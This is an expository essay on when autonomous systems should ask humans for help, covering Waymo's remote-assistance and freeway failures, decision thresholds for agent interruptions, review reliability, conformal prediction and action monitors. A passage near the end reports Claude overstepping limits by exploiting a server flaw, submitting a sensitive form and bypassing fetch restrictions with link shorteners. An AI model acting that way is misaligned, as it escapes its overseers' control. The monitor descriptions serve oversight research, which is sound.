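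Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here because a rule in the software produced the questions that overwhelmed the staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some of the cars were blocking each other, and an assistant who deals with one car at a time may not be able to see which to move first.

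In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill on remote assistance. It would set standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals take and what companies must report. None of these standards would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. A rule requiring companies to show that they could handle a citywide surge, or clear their cars off the road without one-to-one help, would address that problem more directly.

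### Planning with a software agent

A software agent can settle many questions with its user before it starts. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, drafts a list of steps for the user to edit and accept before it carries them out. It can also ask for approval before an action that may be hard to undo. In Cocoa, a researcher and an agent write a plan together in a shared document. The researcher can give some steps to the agent, keep others, and change the result of one step before the next one uses it.

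The plan for the database migration might have eight lines, while the log will have four hundred commands. The engineer can read the plan in a minute, notice that the last line deletes the old tables, and cross that line out. But the line "copy all 60 tables" doesn't show whether the agent will switch off the check on orders while copying. The agent may not have planned that step yet, because it only adds it when the copying turns out to be slow.

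People who use coding agents already divide the work roughly along these lines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

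These averages count all decisions equally, whatever their consequences. If Claude makes 80% of the execution decisions in a migration, one of them may be the command that deletes the only backup. A typical session had about four turns, in each of which the person gave an instruction and Claude took around ten actions, so people had several chances to change direction rather than just approving a complete plan at the start. Claude took about 16 actions per turn where it made most of the planning decisions, compared with eight where the person kept control of execution.

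Anthropic also found that an instruction from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12. After adjustment for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, and others 5% to 7%.

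Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. It seems plausible that such a person writes better goals and limits and notices sooner when the work departs from them, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and it based the expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons may therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code, and it left out sessions that ran without a person, where instructions have to last longest.

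### When the plan meets something new

The main objection to relying on a plan is that whoever approves it can't foresee what the system will encounter. This matters more for longer tasks, and the tasks that agents can complete are getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic was citing METR's evaluations as evidence that the leading models could complete software tasks that would take a person hours.

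Suppose that each hour's worth of work has a chance $q$ of turning up something the plan doesn't cover. The chance that the plan lasts for $h$ hours is

$$(1-q)^h$$

If, for illustration, the chance $q$ of a surprise the plan didn't anticipate is 5% per hour, a plan for a one-hour task holds 95% of the time and a plan for a 20-hour task holds 36% of the time. A capable agent will handle many of these surprises sensibly, but it will make its own choices in situations the engineer never considered, and the engineer's approval of the plan doesn't cover those choices.

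Reviewing a plan in advance also can't catch some of the most damaging mistakes, because the agent makes them after the plan is written. In the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues traced, the agent usually went wrong while it was still reading the code. A person who reviewed the plan "find the cause, fix it, run the tests" beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it.

One response is to approve less work at a time. At a checkpoint, the agent stops and reports what it has found, and the person confirms or changes the rest of the plan. In the example above, with a checkpoint after every four hours' worth of work, each stretch would have an 81% chance of passing without a surprise, and the engineer would see any surprise before it affected more than four hours' worth of work. For a bug fix, a natural checkpoint is after the agent reads the code and before it edits anything, when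 it can state the suspected cause. How often to stop depends on how disruptive each interruption is. A checkpoint still fails if the person sees only the agent's summary and that summary is wrong.

The other reply is to keep revising the limits with experience. This can be much faster than repairing the system. According to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), when Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather restrictions and updated their maps while still developing a software fix.

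Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway roadworks show how hard it is to get such a revision right. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because they failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, made more remote assistance available for cars that entered roadworks, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

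Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars again entered an active closure in the autumn, on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

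Each revision came after cars had already made the mistake, so people on the road bore the risk while Waymo learned where the limit should be. The revisions also differed in what the cars needed to follow them. A car can stay out of roadworks only if it recognises them, which the cars had repeatedly failed to do. It can stay off freeways using only a map, but that rule also prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone well. The engineer with the database faces the same choice. An agent told not to overload the live server has to predict the overload, while a scheduler can enforce a rule to copy only between midnight and five, though the migration then takes several nights.

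## Weighing the cost of an interruption against the cost of an error

If the database agent asks for approval before every command, the engineer might as well do the migration by hand. If it never asks, one wrong deletion can outweigh the benefit of using the agent. Decision theory offers a way to decide whether the agent should ask before each action, by comparing the average burden of an interruption with the harm it prevents.

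### A threshold for a single action

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. A text classifier estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help with the message on the screen. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment by itself.

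Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants an appointment. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its value if the user wants one and its value if not, weighted by the probability of each case. Suppose, with made-up values, that filling in the appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0.2 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants it and 0.8 if not. The expected utilities are then $0.2 + 0.8p$ for filling it in, $1 - 0.6p$ for doing nothing and $0.8 + 0.1p$ for asking. LookOut should do nothing if $p$ is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 86%, and fill in the appointment if it is higher.

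These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut's threshold for opening one should be higher. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold should be lower. Timing also matters. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening their calendars, so that LookOut could wait that long before offering help.

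An agent partway through a task usually has to choose between acting and asking first. The table gives made-up values for a command that deletes old database tables.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.02 |
| $q$ | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action | 0.7 |
| $L$ | Loss if a wrong action goes ahead | 5,000 |
| $c$ | Cost of the reviewer's time and attention | 5 |
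| $w$ | Cost of waiting for the answer | 1 or 200 |
| $f$ | Chance that the reviewer blocks a good action | 0.05 |
| $G$ | Value of a good action | 100 |

Acting alone is worth $(1-e)G - eL$ on average. If the agent asks, a good action goes ahead with probability $1-f$ and a wrong one with probability $1-q$, so asking is worth

$$(1-e)(1-f)G - e(1-q)L - c - w$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should ask if

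$$e\,q\,L > c + w + (1-e)\,f\,G$$

Whether an interruption is worthwhile depends on how the loss that the reviewer prevents on average compares with the total loss from the reviewer's time, the delay and the good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks.

If nothing depends on the deletion, waiting costs about 1. The review prevents an average loss of $0.02 \times 0.7 \times 5{,}000 = 70$ and costs $5 + 1 + 4.9 = 10.9$, so the agent should ask. Suppose instead that the live server's disk is full, customers can't place orders, and deleting the tables would free the space. Waiting might then cost 200. The review still prevents an average loss of 70 but costs 209.9, so the agent should delete the tables without asking.

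Solving for $e$ gives the error rate above which asking is worthwhile:

$$e^* = \frac{c + w + fG}{qL + fG}$$

The agent should ask a human when its probability of error exceeds the break-even point, which is 0.31% in the deliberative task, where waiting costs 1, and 6.0% in the reactive task, where waiting costs 200. The agent is equally reliable in both tasks, but its probability of error lies between these two thresholds, so it should ask in the deliberative task and act alone in the reactive one.

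Handing over the rest of the job calls for a different comparison. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one. If the senior succeeds with probability $r$, the handover costs $h$, and the junior has $n$ steps left at a cost of $s$ each, the junior should hand over when its own chance of success is below

$$r - \frac{h}{L} + \frac{n s}{L}$$

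With $r = 0.95$, $h = 50$, $L = 5{,}000$ and 40 steps left at a cost of 1 each, the threshold is 94.8%. It falls to 94% by the last step, because handing over no longer saves the cost of the junior's remaining work.

### When nobody answers

An agent that asks a question doesn't know when, or whether, it will get an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how this caused trouble in their own research group at the University of Southern California. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch.

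The first version learned from users' past answers when to ask and what to do. Once Friday had asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then told it to decide by itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but the failures that followed were dramatic:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
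- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.

A fixed timeout returns the decision to the agent even if the agent can't make it well. Scerri and colleagues replaced the timeout with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of handing over the decision, extending the deadline and taking the decision back. For example, the agent Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and decide alone if the user still hasn't answered.

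Their formulas imply a rule for how long to wait. Suppose the person's decision is worth $D$ more than the agent's, and the person takes $\tau$ minutes to answer on average. Suppose also that the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has already waited. Waiting another minute then gains about $D/\tau$ on average, so the agent should keep waiting as long as another minute costs less than $D/\tau$.

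Users of Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. If $D$ is 60, waiting is worthwhile when each minute costs less than 12 for a user at a workstation, or less than 1 for a user on a handheld device. Six colleagues in the meeting room, each losing 1 per minute, bring the cost to 6 per minute, so Friday should wait for a user at a desk but not for one who is out.

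If waiting for a human is worthwhile at the start and each minute of delay does the same harm, waiting stays worthwhile. The agent should then never take the decision back from the human. This applies to deleting the old tables in an ordinary migration, where the fiftieth hour of delay does as little harm as the first. When a disk is filling up, each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, so the agent needs a fallback.

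Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of several strategies for meetings. "Small" here means a small meeting in which the user takes an active part, and "large" means a large one in which the user mostly listens.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
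| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 million billion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The implausible negative numbers come from assuming that the cost of keeping people waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the numbers. Asking the user before deciding alone helps a great deal at small meetings, but gains nothing at the large one if the user is away. Postponing helps most when the user will probably answer, but not immediately.

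The final version of Friday planned ahead with a Markov decision process, a method for comparing sequences of actions whose results are uncertain. It penalized each further postponement of a meeting more heavily and ruled out a fourth. Users could also forbid actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the new version never repeated the four failures. But the system had only about ten regular users, including its designers, and nobody ran the two versions side by side.

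How often an agent asks its user was a poor measure of its caution. As the researchers raised the cost of rescheduling, Friday asked in more situations at first and then in fewer. It could act alone when the cost was low, because mistakes did little harm, and it could confidently leave the meeting time unchanged when the cost was very high. It needed its user's judgement mostly at costs between these extremes.

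The planning wasn't always necessary either. Costs and response times for choosing speakers at research meetings hardly varied from week to week, so three lines of code that asked a person and then decided alone closed the auctions at about the same time as the full program.

### Several agents sharing one person

Many engineers now supervise several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person and each lack one piece of information. An agent can look for the information in old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and each period a task is unfinished.

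An agent that has other work to do while it waits for an answer may need to ask sooner than one that doesn't. A purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can ask its manager and compare prices in the meantime. If it has already compared prices, it may do better to search past orders before asking.

It also helps if the agent can keep searching after it asks a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one example, this option reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50% to 75%. A company that rewards agents for asking rarely would therefore raise the total cost of running some of them.

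With several agents, no priority score calculated for each task separately always gives the right order. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two questions are waiting for a person. Task A is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and the agent has only a 10% chance. The person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives whose answer only the person knows, B should go first, because the agent will probably find A's answer itself, leaving the person free sooner for the third task.

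The cost of waiting, $w$, therefore has to include the delay a question causes for everyone behind it in the queue. During San Francisco's power cut, a confirmation request that made sense for one Waymo car added to the wait for all the others. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model treats every answer as correct, so it does not account for people who answer worse when they have many questions.

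### How often to check a long task

The threshold for a single action also doesn't account for later steps that build on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* starts from observations of eight people supervising commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. They usually checked the final result and, if it was wrong, read from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid everything from there.

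The researchers turned this cycle into a model that schedules checks to save time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected time from there to the end is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that all the new steps are right and $P_m$ is the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one. $V(k)$ is the expected time remaining once the user has verified step $k$, with the best choice of later checks. It is zero after the last step, so a computer can work backwards from there to find the best schedule. (The formula here treats each kind of time cost as the same at every step, though the model lets them vary.)

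Suppose a task has three steps, and checking, diagnosing or redoing a step each takes 1 unit of time. This example leaves out correction time because the user has to correct every error regardless of when they check. If each step is right 60% of the time and the user checks every step, a step needs $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ checks on average. The 0.67 failures each add one unit of diagnosis and one of redoing. The total is 3 units per step, or 9 for the task.

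If the user checks only at the end, an error at any step costs 4 units of diagnosis and redoing combined. An early error is quick to find but leaves more to redo, and a late one is the reverse. The expected time is

$$V(0) = 1 + 0.4\,[4 + V(0)] + 0.24\,[4 + V(1)] + 0.144\,[4 + V(2)]$$

With checks only at the end, $V(2) = 3$ and $V(1) \approx 6.07$, which gives $V(0) \approx 10.04$. Checking every step is therefore better.

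| Chance that each step is right | Check every step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.0 | 10.04 |
| 80% | 5.25 | 4.56 |

At 80%, checking at the end is better, and the two schedules break even at about 71%. But the result at 80% depends on the model including diagnosis even when the user has just checked a single step and already knows which one is wrong. Without that unneeded diagnosis, the two schedules take 4.50 and 4.51 units, so waiting until the end is no longer better.

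The researchers then tested their schedules on 48 people, who each supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The agent's speed and errors were scripted, so only the timing of the checks differed. Scheduled checks along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end.

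The scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues, and by Shen and colleagues, that coding agents often make their decisive error early.

The average saving probably overstates what people would gain from the same agent in normal use. The paired comparisons used trials with an error, but at the reliability the researchers assumed (87.5% to 93% per step), about a third of tasks would have no errors. In those tasks, extra checks only add time. The participants also knew what the finished task should look like, which made each check fairly easy.

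As agents improve, checks should become rarer, but more slowly than errors do. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies an old rule for saving copies of long computations to agents that return to the last checkpoint after an error. If a check costs as much as $s$ steps and each step fails with probability $e$, the best interval between checks is roughly

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{s}{e}}$$

If a check takes as long as four steps and 1% of steps fail, the agent should stop about every 20 steps. If the failure rate falls to a quarter of that, the interval only doubles, to about 40.

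This works only if a check takes about the same effort however much it covers. If the effort is proportional to the number of steps, grouping them saves nothing and the best interval is a single step. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. In the 48-person study, checks that covered only recent steps took 38% less time on average, but the engineer also has to stop other work for each check, however short.

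### When the error rate is uncertain

All these calculations need a value for $e$, and language models don't reliably estimate their own. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or ask a person. In the simplest version of the threshold, where the reviewer is always right and waiting does no harm, a model should ask if $e > c/L$. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

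When the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some models switched from asking to acting at about 53%, while others still tended to ask at 90% or more. Without that information, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the cases tested. Training one small model to work out the expected costs brought its choices close to perfect, but only while it was given the accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. (How to estimate the chance of error during a run is a separate problem.)

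A rough estimate of the error rate is good enough when it is far from the threshold. In the ordinary deletion, the agent should ask at any error rate above 0.31%, so an estimate of 2% could be six times too high without changing the decision. With the full disk, asking would be worthwhile only if the true rate were at least three times the estimate.

Showing that an agent is reliable enough to stop asking is much harder. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that certifying an error rate below some limit with 95% confidence requires a run of checked cases with no errors, and that the number needed is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 0.31%, that is about 950 deletions. An engineer who has seen the agent make 20 good deletions has almost no evidence that its error rate is that low.

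### When the reviewer misses errors

The example assumed a 70% chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, which may be too high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks provided. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), and they were highly confident in the result in 79% of the tasks where they failed.

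When $q = 0.39$, asking before the ordinary deletion is still well worth its cost of 10.9, because it prevents an average loss of 39. But most of the risk remains, with an average loss of 61 after the review, compared with 30 when $q$ is 0.7.

Success rates also varied widely around the average. Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. At 8%, the review would prevent an average loss of only 8, so the agent shouldn't ask. Asking people for help with the errors they find hardest to see may waste their time, and another safeguard, such as an automatic row count, would be more useful.

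The threshold also treats $q$ and $c$ as separate, although a reviewer who spends longer usually finds more. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Tools that speed up review don't necessarily improve $q$. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

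Lijo models how long a sensible reviewer should look. If finding an error takes an average of $\kappa$ minutes of steady checking, the chance of catching it within $v$ minutes is $1 - \exp(-v/\kappa)$. The best checking time is then

$$v = \kappa \ln\frac{e}{e_0}, \qquad e_0 = \frac{\kappa}{L - R}$$

where $R$ is the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds. If $e$ is below $e_0$, checking isn't worth the time at all. With $\kappa = 5$ minutes, $R = 10$ and $L = 600$, $e_0$ is about 0.85%. A reviewer facing an error rate of 20% should spend about 16 minutes and will catch 96% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer should spend about 4 minutes and will catch 58%.

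In both cases, errors get through in about 0.85% of all the work. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the result until its error rate falls below 0.85%. A designer who measures $q$ on a poor agent and assumes it will be the same for a good one will expect too much from the review.

A reviewer who trusts the agent too much misses more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another AI from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment doesn't show how far people would react the same way, and fatigue may affect them too.

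### When an error can't be undone

The checkpoint model relies on being able to undo and redo a wrong step, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. *When Should Users Check?* counts only time as a cost and suggests adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how recoverable they are. By default, its gate prompts a person before any action in the three least recoverable classes. The company that runs the agent has to supply the backups and recovery commands, so an action classed as recoverable from a backup may not be recoverable if nobody made one. Some consequences also remain after recovery, since people who read a public message still know what it said after someone deletes it.

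Undoing an action may be possible but costly. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes the cost of undoing an action if everything goes well from the maximum cost that the agent can guarantee. The paper suggests that an agent could ask a person before acting if it can't guarantee an acceptable maximum.

If an action can be undone, $L$ falls to roughly the cost of undoing it. Suppose the agent keeps the old tables under new names for a month, and restoring them would cost 200. A review would then prevent an average loss of $0.02 \times 0.7 \times 200 = 2.8$, which is less than the review's cost of 10.9, so the agent needn't ask.

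| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 100 |
| Ask, then delete if approved | 40.9 |
| Rename without asking | 4, plus a month's storage |

Unless storage is expensive, renaming costs less than either kind of deletion. A rule that compares only acting with asking would never find it.

Economists call part of this advantage "quasi-option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open while new information arrives. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and argues that maximising expected value will systematically undervalue it. This is a fair criticism of calculations that treat each decision as the last one, but not of expected value as such, because a calculation that includes later choices also counts the value of keeping them open. Friday's planning counted this value when it postponed a meeting to get a better answer.

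### When a loss has no agreed price

The threshold puts the reviewer's time, customers' orders and lost data on a single scale. Lost orders have a market value, but there is no generally accepted value for an injury or a leaked medical record. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, says designers should either fix the weights between different kinds of cost in advance or report each kind separately, with its own limits.

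Refusing to set a price doesn't avoid the problem, because a threshold implies one. Horvitz notes this about thresholds that people choose directly. Suppose a company requires approval for deletions that go wrong once in 10,000 times, and the other values are as before. That rule makes sense on these terms only if a wrong deletion costs at least

$$\frac{5 + 1 + 5}{0.0001 \times 0.7} \approx 157{,}000$$

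The company may well think so, but it can now check whether it does.

It is often easier to calculate how large the loss from an error must be to change the decision. Lijo does this for tools that save time but let more errors through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In the deletion example, asking is worthwhile if the loss from a wrong deletion is more than about 780 when the loss from waiting is 1, or about 15,000 when the loss from waiting is 200. The engineer can probably judge whether the loss from a wrong deletion is above or below 780 without knowing its exact size.

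The average loss $L$ doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A wrong action that always costs 5,000 and one that costs 500,000 once in a hundred times have the same $L$, but the second might bankrupt a small company. The party that pays for interruptions may also differ from the one harmed by errors. A robotaxi company pays its remote assistants, while a pedestrian bears most of the harm if a car goes ahead without asking. If the company counts only its own costs, it will set $L$ too low and its cars will ask for help too rarely. A fixed ban or a compulsory approval gate is cruder than a threshold, but it doesn't depend on how the company values other people's injuries.

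## Who or what calls for the intervention

Someone or something has to notice, while the system is running, when an interruption is worthwhile. The event or rule that leads to an intervention is called its trigger. In the database migration, the engineer may spot a bad command and stop the agent, or the agent may ask for help. A separate program may check each command and raise an alarm if one looks harmful, or the database may hold every deletion until the engineer approves it.

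| Trigger | What it depends on knowing | How it fails when seconds count | How it fails when there is time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides | What the system is about to do, and that it is wrong | The person is looking elsewhere, or waits to see whether the system will react | Nobody is reading the log when the damage happens |
| The system asks | That it may be wrong, or lacks permission | The request leaves too little time for an answer | The system is confident and wrong, so it doesn't ask |
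| A separate monitor flags an action | What a bad action looks like from outside | It waits to rule out a false alarm, and the delay uses up the window | It misses errors that leave no sign, or raises so many alarms that people ignore them |
| A fixed rule fires | Which type of action this is | It stops to ask when stopping is dangerous | It holds up harmless actions and misses harmful ones that nobody listed |

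In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking down and the car's alert came too late to help. A fixed rule can work better if it alerts the driver early. For example, a car can use a map to alert its driver minutes before the motorway ends, but it can't use one to warn of stationary lorries, because maps don't show them.

If the system can wait, what the trigger can detect matters more than how fast it is. A coding agent's errors often become visible only after the run can no longer be recovered, so an engineer who relies on watching the screen will often intervene too late.

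### When the system asks

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, set by subtracting the break-even error rate from 100%. In the ordinary deletion, where that rate was 0.31%, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.69% sure. If it overestimates its accuracy by one percentage point, it may not ask when it should.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports that language models seldom express doubt unprompted and are strongly overconfident when asked how sure they are. It also reports that only 10 of the 50 works considered uncertainty about the human, such as whether the person could judge the question.

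Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can work around inaccurate confidence by turning unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a program that decides when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. KnowNo keeps every option that reaches a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

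The cutoff comes from 400 example scenarios in which the researchers knew the right option. To allow a failure rate of 15%, KnowNo sets the cutoff at a score that the right option reached in 341 of the 400. If a new scenario comes from the same source, its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so it reaches the cutoff with a probability of at least $341/401 \approx 85\%$. In general, if $C$ is the set of options that remain and $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate allowed,

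$$\Pr(\text{right option} \in C) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Ren and colleagues chose a slightly more cautious cutoff so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they gave each example the score of its lowest-scoring correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

This works even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 favoured the last two options listed, whatever they were. It still met its planning target of 85%, but asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for a better model. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. Without help, the success rate was 38%.

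The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. With a target of 85% and requests for help in 67% of scenarios, all 15 permitted failures per 100 could fall among the 33 scenarios in which the robot acts alone. It could then be wrong in 45% of its unsupervised actions and still meet the target. (The guarantee permits this, but that doesn't mean it happened.)

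The guarantee also holds only if new scenarios resemble the examples, the person always answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. A robotaxi calibrated on ordinary traffic would not have this guarantee during a citywide power cut. KnowNo's robot also has the advantage that it can stand still while it waits for an answer. If a car is three seconds from hitting a lorry and both braking and swerving remain plausible, it is too late to ask the driver.

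More recently, researchers have often trained a model to decide when to ask, instead of setting a cutoff on its scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, trained a small model to weigh expected costs. In Moghaddam and Alipour's review, nine works used a learned policy for intervening and six used a rule or threshold. Such training can help a system handle its own uncertainty better, but a system may also need to stop when it isn't uncertain.

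Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A trigger based on doubt about success may not fire in such cases, because an agent can be sure that a workaround will succeed even when it lacks permission to use it.

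Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It also collected these cases because Claude had done something wrong, so they don't show how often Claude stops and asks. But they are a good reason not to rely only on the agent to call for help. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a limit that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

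### Fixed rules and separate monitors

A fixed rule needs the least judgement because it only has to recognise a type of action, such as a large payment or the deletion of a table. It works best when it is enforced where the action takes effect. A rule that searches the agent's commands for the word "delete" will miss a deletion inside a script, whereas a hold in the database applies to every deletion. Rules about amounts are harder to write. An agent that must ask before paying more than 500 euros can pay two 300-euro invoices without asking, even if both are fraudulent.

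A monitor can assess each action in context. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how the coding tool Cursor combines such a monitor with fixed rules. Many commands run without review because they are on an approved list or confined to an isolated environment. The monitor, a small language model, reviews the others before they run. It can open files first, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does. If the monitor blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without asking the user.

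Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations in this mode include at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure how often the monitor interrupts people, but not how many harmful actions it lets through. When the developers ran the same test case repeatedly, the monitor sometimes allowed it six times and blocked it four. They took this as a sign that their instructions were too vague and tightened them.

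Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 2 of the 400 commands in the migration are wrong, and that a monitor catches 70% of wrong commands and flags 2% of good ones. On average it raises 1.4 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 15% of its alarms are right. An engineer who has dismissed several false alarms may well dismiss the correct one too. Sending most alarms back to the agent, as Cursor does, gives the engineer fewer to check, but the agent then has to recognise which ones are right.

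Companies also differ in what happens between the alarm and the human response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so safety doesn't depend on a quick response. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, with an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take 180 steps in half an hour, which is far too many if one of them could be a deletion.

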